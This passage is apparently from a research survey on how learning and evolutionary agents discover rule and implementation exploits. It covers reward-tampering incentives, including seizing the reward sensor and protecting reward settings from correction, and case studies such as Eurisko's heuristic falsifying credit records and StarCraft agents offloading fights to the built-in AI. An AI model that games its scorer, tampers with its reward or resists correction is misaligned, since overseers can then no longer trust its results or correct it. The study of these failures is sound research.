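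Finding a long exploit therefore does not always require a predictor. If each step leads to an observably new state, such as a character sinking further into a wall, a model-free learner can find the exploit through curiosity about untried moves. Curiosity would not help with the ten-input sequence, because the screen looks the same after nine correct inputs as after nine wrong ones.

Exploits that allow only one attempt are harder still to learn by trial and error. If a failed attempt permanently shuts the agent down, it cannot learn from the failure, and if it succeeds, it may never have another occasion to use what it learned. An agent could succeed by luck, or because a habit from other situations happened to fit, but reliable success on the first attempt requires useful information beforehand. Similarly, Richens and colleagues argue that an animal or machine that must solve varied tasks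 without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it, would have to satisfy their theorem's competence condition and would therefore have learned a world model.

### Planning to change the reward

An agent that plans may have a reason to use an exploit it has never used. Everitt and colleagues analyse this for reward tampering. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They draw the environment as a diagram in which arrows show what can influence what. If a path runs from an action through the reward function to a later reward, tampering may increase that reward. An arrow shows only that an influence is possible, so they can use the diagram to rule out an incentive but not to prove that one exists.

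Their grid of rocks and diamonds shows how a planner could work this out. With one diamond and two rocks, an agent can get a reward of up to 2 per step under the faulty settings, 1 under the corrected settings, and 3 under settings that reward both rocks and diamonds.

Suppose the agent once stepped on the tile that controls the diamond reward while the goal area was empty. Its reward did not change, so a model-free learner had nothing to reinforce. A model-based agent could record that the tile changes the diamond reward, combine this with what it knows about pushing objects, and calculate that the whole plan yields a reward of 3 per step. It would then be tampering deliberately the first time it used the tile to increase its reward. The agent still needs a source of information about the tile, such as earlier experience, the designers or generalisation from similar cases.

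An agent may know how to tamper with its reward and still have no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge simulated futures with their current reward function instead of the one they would have later. Under certain assumptions, such an agent gains nothing by raising its future reward settings, even if its model correctly predicts what the tiles do. Some versions would try to protect the current settings from correction, while others would have no reason to influence them.

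Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, argued that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to take over the sensor that reports their reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes how far such arguments apply to trained agents. It is mainly about model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin reinforces its bin-related behaviour, but does not reinforce pressing the button that delivers the reward if the agent has never pressed it. The essay also says that convergence guarantees assume far more exploration than any real agent would do. It accepts that an agent that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach.

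The essay and the incentive analysis agree about what would earn the most reward but disagree about whether training produces agents that choose plans by predicted reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an advanced agent may conclude that the goal is for the reward itself to be sent, since no observation can refute this. The essay starts from much the same ambiguity but expects a different result, because training on reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, including the completed task. Rewards alone cannot distinguish the two when they always occur together in training.

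### What general competence implies

The theorem by Richens and colleagues is the best theoretical case for a link between capable behaviour and a world model. It assumes that the agent is competent at many multi-step goals, sees the whole state and acts deterministically. It also assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The faulty corridor meets the assumptions about the environment if arriving at cell 9 sends the robot back to the start instead of ending the run.

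An observer could use the theorem's either-or goals to test for the missing wall. The agent must step left from cell 0 n times, and its first action commits it to either at most k of the attempts leading to cell 9 or more than k doing so. The observer repeats the test for different values of k and notes where the agent's choice switches. In the corridor, every attempt succeeds, so a competent agent commits to "more than k" whenever k is below n. The theorem's error bound contains the factor P(1 − P), which is zero for a transition that always happens, so the observer would recover the bug exactly.

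An agent that meets the theorem's conditions in the faulty corridor therefore has the missing wall encoded in its policy. But the conditions already require competence at goals that involve it, so the theorem does not show how the agent learned about the missing wall, or that an agent needs a model before it can find a bug.

Richens and colleagues prove the exemption for short-sighted agents by constructing an agent that makes the best choice for every goal about the next state, whatever the transition probabilities are. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about one-step goals in a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average. A Q-learner with γ = 0 can exploit the missing wall without information about transitions. If it starts next to the gap, it will learn to step through for the immediate reward of 8, and the value it stores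 in its table does not include where the robot lands.

Agents can also be competent in one part of an environment and ignorant of another. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test for knowledge of individual transitions and point out that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics irrelevant to its tasks. If a transition passes their test with goals of up to 50 steps, a perfect agent's estimate of its probability is off by at most about 0.01. The original bound allows about ten times that error for an event that happens half the time. A robot trained only to walk right may know most of the corridor this precisely and know nothing about the wall. Nayebi similarly writes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test.

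The theorem recovers only transition probabilities, which are not knowledge of the implementation. If a second designer deliberately built a secret passage from cell 0 to cell 9, the same training could produce the same agent.

### Discovery, repetition and transfer

An agent discovers an exploit when it first produces the behaviour. It repeats the exploit when it can produce that behaviour again in the same environment, and transfers the exploit when it uses the behaviour under changed conditions. People who say exploiting bugs requires a world model may mean any of these.

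A model-free learner has to reach a bug through exploration. A model of the environment can reduce the number of real attempts needed, if it predicts correctly in places the agent has not visited. Knowing the implementation could help most when the bug requires a sequence of inputs that the game gives no hint of, because an agent that knew how the game stored its data might work out which inputs would corrupt it.

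An agent can repeat an elaborate glitch without any information about why it works. Laidlaw and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment an agent can learn a fixed sequence of actions, and that the Atari games they discuss have only 30 possible starts and are deterministic after that. A stored list of button presses can then reproduce the glitch. If the starting position or timing varies, the agent has to respond to what it observes, but it can do this without planning.

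A predictor becomes useful when the goal changes but the environment stays the same. Suppose the prize in cell 9 is worth only 5, so the bug returns 4.5 and the robot prefers the coin. The designers then raise the prize to 8. A planner that has recorded where the missing wall leads can switch to the bug as soon as it learns of the change, but a model-free robot has to reach the larger prize by chance before its entries change.

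*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well across a range of changes to how its environment works. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Such a causal model might cover walls, doors and prizes without representing the code behind them.

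Successful transfer alone is also weak evidence that an agent knows the implementation. A model-free agent trained in many buggy corridors might learn to push against every wall, and this habit would work in a new corridor with the same fault. An agent that understood the Python code would expect the fault only at the low end, because position −1 wraps round to the end of a list, while reading a position beyond the end causes an error. Going to the low end on its first attempt, in a new layout where training had given it no reason to favour that end, would be much better evidence that the agent represented the program.

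## Case reports from evolutionary search

An evolutionary search usually has no model for predicting the environment and no representation of the program or hardware that runs the candidates. If such a search finds an implementation exploit, it does so without needing either. Since the early 1980s, researchers have reported cases in electronic circuits, simulated creatures and game-playing programs.

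### Thompson's tone discriminator

The most closely studied case comes from the mid-1990s. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search that tested every candidate on a real chip. It was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits in total specified what the cells did and how they connected to their neighbours.

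The task was to distinguish square-wave tones of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

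The search began with 50 random bit strings. The computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings in that generation descended from parents that tended to have high scores, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The table shows how the best circuit behaved as the search went on.

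| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady low | Steady high |

A copied square wave is high half the time and averages about 2.5 volts, so the circuit at generation 650 already achieved nearly half of the largest possible difference, though it was far from solving the task. Rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100, and Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000. Earlier attempts had failed with a scorer that checked only whether the output was above or below the logical-1 threshold. As with the long input sequences discussed above, the search needed a score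 that rose with partial progress.

Only about half of the cells and wires lay on any path to the output. To find which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 that the circuit needed. A few of these had no connected path to the output. Holding some of them constant caused only stray pulses or a small delay, but holding one constant degraded the circuit severely, even though its output was not connected to anything.

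These tests show that some cells influenced the others by a route outside the normal wiring. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. Later work partly explained the effect. The unconnected cells are on or next to signal paths where tiny delays matter, and changing those delays in a simulation had similar results.

How the circuit measures time is still not fully understood. Later probing found no activity inside it during almost all of each high input pulse, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), mention parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of a chip's parts to store a little charge, as a possible mechanism.

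The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range, centred on about 31 °C, that the chip went through during the search. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Each change shifted the frequency at which the output switched, so the output for one of the tones sometimes pulsed to the wrong value. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

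Whether this counts as an exploit depends on whose intentions define the environment. Thompson deliberately let the search use the physics of the silicon, and the circuit did the task, so it was not an exploit by Thompson's intentions. But the chip's makers intended its cells to work as logic gates. An engineer who wanted one design for every chip of that type would also object to a circuit that depended on the details of a single region. Thompson planned to address this dependence by scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, much as Jakobi proposed varying the arbitrary parts of a simulator.

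The experiment also had a clear implementation exploit in the scorer. A circuit that wires its input to its output should score zero, because both tones have the same average voltage. But the measuring device responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so these useless circuits earned a small reward, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson removed the reward by adjusting two constants in the scoring formula. The search was given no information about transistors, temperature or the measuring device.

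### The evolved radio

Layzell ran a related experiment on an "evolvable motherboard", a board of computer-controlled analogue switches that connect plug-in components. The goal was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. Oscillators normally get their timing from a capacitor, and Layzell left capacitors out to see whether the search could produce an oscillator without them.

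A network of transistors oscillates only under precise conditions that almost never arise by chance, as Layzell found in preliminary runs that rewarded nothing but oscillation. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample. The constant k converts frequencies to volts, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts, so a perfectly steady wave at the target frequency adds 3 to the score. A wave that wandered between 20 and 25 kHz and averaged 22.5 kHz would add about 2.2. Below 60 Hz, only the amplitude counted. The scorer took 20 samples, 0.1 milliseconds apart, so it observed each circuit for just 2 milliseconds.

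Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals stayed steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near, which is consistent with such a high resistance.

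The fitness function and the hardware both contributed to this implementation exploit. Layzell rewarded noise, and the short sample made a passing signal look like a steady one. A longer sample would probably have removed the incentive to use such signals, and shielding the board would have blocked them.

The evolved radio probably started with circuits that amplified any noise. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that a single key mutation then made it possible to pick up radio frequencies. In a circuit that already amplified its input, such a mutation could have raised the score immediately. Nobody had given the search an aerial or any information about radio waves.

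Other circuits produced the right output but came to depend on the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. These circuits scored well in unintended ways, even though the score rewarded the right thing.

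### Free energy and distant moves

Simulated creatures are simpler cases because their designers could usually identify the fault. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several from the work of Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. When Sims scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, they became tall and rigid and fell over. This is a rule exploit, since falling is part of any world with gravity. Each small increase in height presumably raised the score, because a slightly taller creature falls slightly faster.

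In another experiment, Sims rewarded swimming, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. This was an implementation exploit. The simulator used Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats the velocity and the forces as constant within each step. It computes

new position = position + h × velocity

new velocity = velocity + h × acceleration,

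where h is the length of the step. In reality, the force changes as the object moves, so every step introduces a small error.

A weight on a spring shows how these errors can add energy. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω² times its position, where a larger ω means faster swings. The total energy should stay constant, but under the two equations it grows by a factor of exactly 1 + (ωh)² at each step of length h. With steps of a hundredth of a second and ω = 1, or one swing about every six seconds, the energy grows by about 1% per second. If the weight swings ten times as fast, its energy grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after one second.

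Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the example shows why small, fast movements would benefit most from this kind of error. It also suggests how the search could have reached the exploit gradually, without any information about numerical integration. If faster twitching produced more false energy, each small increase in speed would have raised the score.

Sims also rewarded jumping, and creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air when the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way. This is another implementation exploit, but evolution may have found it more abruptly. A random change to the body or its movements could have caused the right contact and immediately earned a high score.

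Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that exploited their simulator less directly. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. For robots that evolved to have only a few cells, the steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells out with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. The exploit depended on two features of the implementation, the rule for choosing the time step and the correction for collisions, but the search had no representation of either.

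Some exploits take hardly any search to find. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and they got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. They applied braking forces too large for the program to store, and it sometimes recorded these as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. The controllers solved the task in very different ways, which suggests that the overflow was easy to reach from many starting points.

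In the same year, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One entrant was an evolved neural network that chose moves by giving coordinates, and its output function could produce extremely large numbers. The network learned to place a move very far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

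The network won by playing a distant move that crashed the opponent's program. The move is legal on an infinite board, but the rules of tic-tac-toe don't include crashes, so this was an implementation exploit. It would be a rule exploit if the organisers had meant the contest to test how programs handle limited memory. The search received board positions and results but no information about how opponents stored their boards. It could still find the exploit because a single large output was enough to win, and each win raised the network's score. The same collection includes an evolutionary search that exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert.

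### Eurisko

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976, had far more knowledge than the other searches. It varied and tested designs, but it also generated heuristics, or rules of thumb, from the results to guide later changes. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes how the program designed fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller. Players had a budget of a trillion credits, and the rules filled more than 100 pages. The program's fleets won the tournament in 1981 and, under revised rules, in 1982.

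Some of Eurisko's designs used loopholes in the rules. When a ship's crew took a hit, its number fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Another design was a tiny, agile ship that ordinary enemy weapons could not hit. While it held the front line, damaged ships could withdraw for repairs, so a losing player could effectively restart the battle. These are unusually clear rule exploits because the rulebooks stated the consequences.

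The scores came from simulated battles. Eurisko started from a conventional fleet of about 20 large ships and at first changed it at random. It then turned patterns in the results, such as the better performance of fleets with more ships and more armour, into new heuristics. The value of the tiny ship was discovered by accident, when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet had been lost.

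Lenat had given Eurisko 146 concepts covering the game's rules and units. About every 12 hours of running time, he also removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He credited the 1981 victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. The fleets are therefore weak evidence about what blind search can do.

Eurisko's other exploit involved its own records. The program stored every concept, including its heuristics, as a record with labelled slots. The Worth slot rated the concept's usefulness as a number, and the My Creator slot named the person or heuristic that had produced it. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat noticed a new heuristic whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. The heuristic was finding the concepts with the highest worth and writing its own name in their My Creator slots.

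Eurisko apparently gave heuristics credit for the valuable concepts they created, so the false entries made this heuristic look productive. Lenat presumably meant the slot to record the true creator, so falsifying it was an implementation exploit. It was also input tampering in the sense used by Everitt and colleagues, because the heuristic corrupted the information used to assign credit. Johnson does not describe how the heuristic arose. Each false entry could raise its worth, which could make the program more likely to run it again. Lenat lists worth among the reasons for preferring one heuristic to another.

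The Eurisko case comes closer than the others to involving implementation knowledge. Slots whose names began with "My" described a concept as a data structure in the program, and heuristics could read and change them. Eurisko therefore had explicit data about part of its own implementation. But editing slots was an ordinary operation for a heuristic, and nothing in the account suggests that the program represented the credit system as faulty or looked for a way to cheat it.

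### Possibility and frequency

Thompson and Layzell describe their algorithms in full, and neither algorithm contains a predictor or any data about the hardware. Either result is enough to refute the claim that a search must plan, or know how its environment works, before it can use unintended features of the implementation. The results do not rule out that an evolved neural network contains information about its environment. A swimming creature's network, for example, might encode something about how the simulated water responds to its movements, and the published accounts describe no test of this.

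*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 "greatest hits" chosen from 90 stories submitted in response to requests on mailing lists. In some of them, the search had found a legitimate solution. The collection doesn't show whether its exploits came from a thousand runs or a million, because researchers whose searches produced no exploits had none to report.

Other biases lead to undercounting. Nobody can report an exploit that went unnoticed, and researchers often fix a bug and never mention it. The organisers conclude that surprises in digital evolution are common, and note that many stories have probably been lost as researchers retired. The number of independent groups with such stories suggests that exploits are not confined to a few badly written simulators, but it doesn't give a rate per run or show which kind of exploit is more common. The organisers say the most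 frequent surprise is likely a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected, but this is a judgement rather than a count.

Details can also change when others retell a case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says that Thompson's circuit worked only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory and used electromagnetic coupling. Thompson reported that the circuit worked perfectly over a ten-degree range and gradually got worse outside it, and he suggested the coupling only as one possible explanation.

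Estimating how often exploits occur requires a count of all runs, including those without an exploit. Bird and Layzell come closest to providing this count. They report that 10 of their 20 runs produced working oscillators, but not how many of the other ten produced a radio.

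## Case reports from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly train agents in games and simulators, and in several of these environments agents have found exploits of both the rules and the implementation. Comparing two exploits in the same environment makes the distinction easier to see, because the rules and often the algorithm stay the same. Like the evolutionary cases, these reports show that such exploits can happen, but not how often they do.

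### Two exploits in a StarCraft benchmark

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) presents a benchmark of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and sees only the area around that unit. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the other side. The benchmark is meant to test skills such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, or retreating just fast enough that the enemy keeps chasing.

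By default, the agents earn reward for damaging enemy units, killing them and winning the battle. Units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that absorb damage first and regenerate if the unit isn't attacked for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let their shields recover and then damage them again. This is a rule exploit because regenerating shields are an ordinary part of StarCraft and the scorer measured the damage correctly.

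A bonus for winning may not prevent this. Suppose the last enemy has lost its shield, and killing it now would earn 310 points, of which 200 are for the win. If the agents first wait for its 50-point shield to return, they can earn 360 points. Samvelyan and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so waiting is better if the shield returns within 14 steps. Once the agents remove the shield again, they face the same choice, and they can repeat the cycle until the battle's time limit is close.

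The second exploit appeared in early experiments without the reward for damage. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalled that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, so StarCraft's built-in AI took over and did the fighting. It is hard to find a loophole in the benchmark's simpler reward, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the fault was instead in the connection between the training program and the game.

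Dharna and colleagues classify this behaviour by its repair, which changed what happens at the boundary. Under the definitions used here, it is an implementation exploit regardless of the repair. The designers wanted to find out whether learning agents could control the units, so the intended environment has no state in which the built-in AI controls them.

The published benchmark supports this reading. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back automatically when an enemy attacks it. Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to find tactics themselves. Although StarCraft units do sometimes act without orders, the ordinary game has no rule that hands a player's army to the computer when the army crosses a line.

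The choice of repair still affects what the agents learn next. Suppose they win 20% of battles when they fight and 90% when the built-in AI fights for them. Their average rewards are −0.6 and 0.8, so a penalty for leaving would change their behaviour only if it were larger than 1.4, whereas changing the boundary would remove the option.

Neither account names the algorithm. The five algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues released with the benchmark are all model-free, and their agents explored by making random moves, all the time at first and 5% of the time after 50,000 steps. Units moving at random will sometimes cross a boundary. If a crossing led to a win, it would have raised the reward long before the agents learned to fight well.

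### Scores that stand in for a goal

An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a simpler rule exploit. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points directly for making progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would still mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled widely in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

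All of these events are part of the game. As in coin farming in the corridor, the agent profits because something valuable reappears. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. Designers therefore can't find such a loophole by reading the reward function alone.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as an extra reward that designers added to guide the agent, but according to OpenAI, those points were the game's own score. That score presumably works for human players because they also want to win the race. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, letting people rate its runs, or training it on many racing games so it would learn that the aim is usually to finish. All three remedies change what the agent is trying to do and leave the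 game as it is.

In NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never succeed, so they would learn nothing from a reward given only for winning. Researchers commonly use the game score instead, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. This is also a rule exploit, since the rules allow players to stay on a level and fight for as long as they survive.

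The same score can produce nearly the opposite behaviour. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the NetHack score. It rushed down into the dungeon before it was strong enough for the monsters, collecting points for each new level and the gold there. An agent can raise its score in several ways that neglect the real goal, and the one it settles on depends on how it learns.

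### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, applied an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary search from the 1970s, to this and seven other Atari games that reinforcement learning researchers use as tests. A neural network with about 1.7 million parameters chose each joystick move from four recent screen images. The search changed the parameters as follows:

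new parameters = old parameters + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

In each round, the search made 798 copies of the network, added different random noise to each and played one game with every copy. ε₁ is the noise in the copy with the highest score, ε₂ the noise in the next best, and so on down to the 50th. The constant σ sets the size of the changes, and the weights w₁ to w₅₀ add up to 1 and favour the better copies. The method doesn't predict what the game will do.

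One solution exploited the rules. The agent scored some points, then stopped progressing through the level and waited for an enemy to come next to it. When it jumped off the pyramid, the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let each training game continue after the first death so that the search could find strategies that span several lives.

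The other solution is almost certainly an implementation exploit. After completing the first level, the agent hopped between platforms in a way that looked random. The game should have moved on to the next round, but instead the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that they do not know why this happens, and nobody has identified the faulty code.

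The bug was hard to find and hard to repeat. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the search three times and tested each final network in 30 games. The three networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The best average after a fifth of the training time was 8,000, and a related algorithm from OpenAI reached at most 12,775 with the full time. Even the best network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, which differed only in how long the agent stood idle at the start. The other eight games, with close to a million points each, account for nearly all of its average.

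A single lucky game would also have had little effect on the search. The weights depend only on each copy's rank, and the best copy gets about 8% of the total, however large its lead. Copies of the network probably had to trigger the bug many times before the search settled on it. The high failure rate suggests that the final network had learned a way of moving that sometimes triggers the bug, without learning what causes it. But an agent that had learned the cause might still fail often if the bug requires exact timing.

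### Ramps and boxes in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither side earned rewards.

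The agents learned with PPO, the model-free algorithm mentioned earlier. The table shows when new strategies appeared.

| Training games so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
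| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Locking the ramps is ordinary play, and the designers provided locks for this sort of purpose. Dharna and colleagues also describe hiders pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the play area. Both methods keep the ramp away from the seekers, but the second is an implementation exploit because solid objects in the intended environment do not pass through walls. It may also work better, since seekers can still climb a locked ramp. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists a similar trick by the seekers, who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

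Riding on boxes, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, is harder to classify. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the program allows this even when the agent isn't touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move the box along with itself.

The best argument for calling surfing a rule exploit is that no part of the program malfunctioned. The designers defined movement as a force and grabbing as a bond between agent and object, and surfing follows from those definitions. Another programmer working from the same definitions would build an environment where surfing works. Baker and colleagues also left surfing in the environment and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, but the cause they quote is how agents move, which the designers chose.

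On the other hand, the designers were modelling a game in which players run around on the floor, and nobody can move a box by standing on it and pulling. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited. They had expected locked ramps to be the last stage, and OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said it had not known that the environment supported some of the strategies. If asked beforehand whether a player could fly a box across the room, they would probably have said no. Box surfing is therefore more likely an implementation exploit, caused by a mistake in the design rather than in the physics engine, although the case is much less clear than the ramp that went through a wall.

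Baker and colleagues also tested whether the trained networks kept track of hidden objects. An agent watched six boxes slide left or right until a wall hid them. The researchers then trained a classifier to read from the agent's memory how many boxes had gone each way. The classifier was very accurate for networks from the first stage, when agents only ran and chased, and much less accurate for networks from every later stage. The agents therefore did not get better at keeping track of hidden objects as their strategies became more elaborate. The test is narrow, since a network could fail it and still hold accurate information about how boxes move when pushed.

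### Rewards for events that never happened

In two other cases, the agent received a reward for something it had not done. One is the hallucinating NetHack agent, which Klissarov and colleagues trained to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. The only reward in this task is 50 points for finding the Oracle. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations.

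Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to add a second reward, but not to choose the agent's moves. They showed Llama 2, a model from Meta, pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and prompted it to pick the one that suggested better play. They trained a separate network to turn these preferences into a number, then used PPO to train the agent on a weighted sum of this number and the reward for finding the Oracle.

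The agent completed the task about 30% of the time, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues, but it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed. It then ate the hallucinogenic corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. The agent approached another monster and left it alone, even when attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The scorer checked only the appearance of nearby characters, so it recorded a success.

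This is most likely an exploit of the scorer's implementation, and the scorer was easy to repair. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that accepts a success only when the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still worked well there, though it succeeded less often.

In the other case, both the game and the scorer had flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that trained an agent to play Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent first learned to imitate people in online videos and then trained with reinforcement learning. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without the player crafting it or spending any materials. The item is useless, and the game does not record a crafting event. But the scorer based the reward on the inventory,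 so the agent received it anyway.

The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items. Since it had no real crafting table, it could not make even a basic tool like a wooden pickaxe. The exploit needed both faults, so it would have failed if the scorer had counted crafting events or if the inventory had shown only real items. This is an implementation exploit because the intended game has no way to obtain a crafted item for free.

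### The cases compared

The table lists the ten exploits. The predictor column shows only whether the learning algorithm used a predictor to plan or to generate experience, because nobody checked these trained networks for information about the exploits. A later section describes an agent that did use a predictor, training inside a learned model of the game Doom.

| Case | Algorithm | What the agent exploited | Kind | Predictor | Repair |
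|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, shields | Not named | Reward for damage to shields that grow back | Rule | Probably none | Designers patched it |
| StarCraft, leaving the area | Not named | Built-in AI took over the units | Implementation | Probably none | New behaviour at the boundary |
| CoastRunners | Reinforcement learning, type not named | Targets that reappear | Rule | Not stated | Suggestions only |
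| NetHack, early levels | Various competition entries | Points for killing monsters | Rule | Not stated | None reported |
| Q*bert, baiting | Evolution strategy | Points that buy back a lost life | Rule | None | None reported |
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | Evolution strategy | Unexplained bug in the game | Implementation | None | None reported |
| Hide-and-seek, ramps | PPO | Objects that pass through walls | Implementation | None | None reported |
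| Hide-and-seek, box surfing | PPO | Force that works off the ground | Probably implementation | None | None, but hiders learned to lock boxes |
| NetHack, Oracle | PPO with a reward from a language model | Scorer that went by appearance | Implementation (scorer) | None | Success counts only without hallucination |
| Minecraft, phantom items | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Display glitch and a scorer that trusted it | Implementation (game and scorer) | None described | Different starting network |

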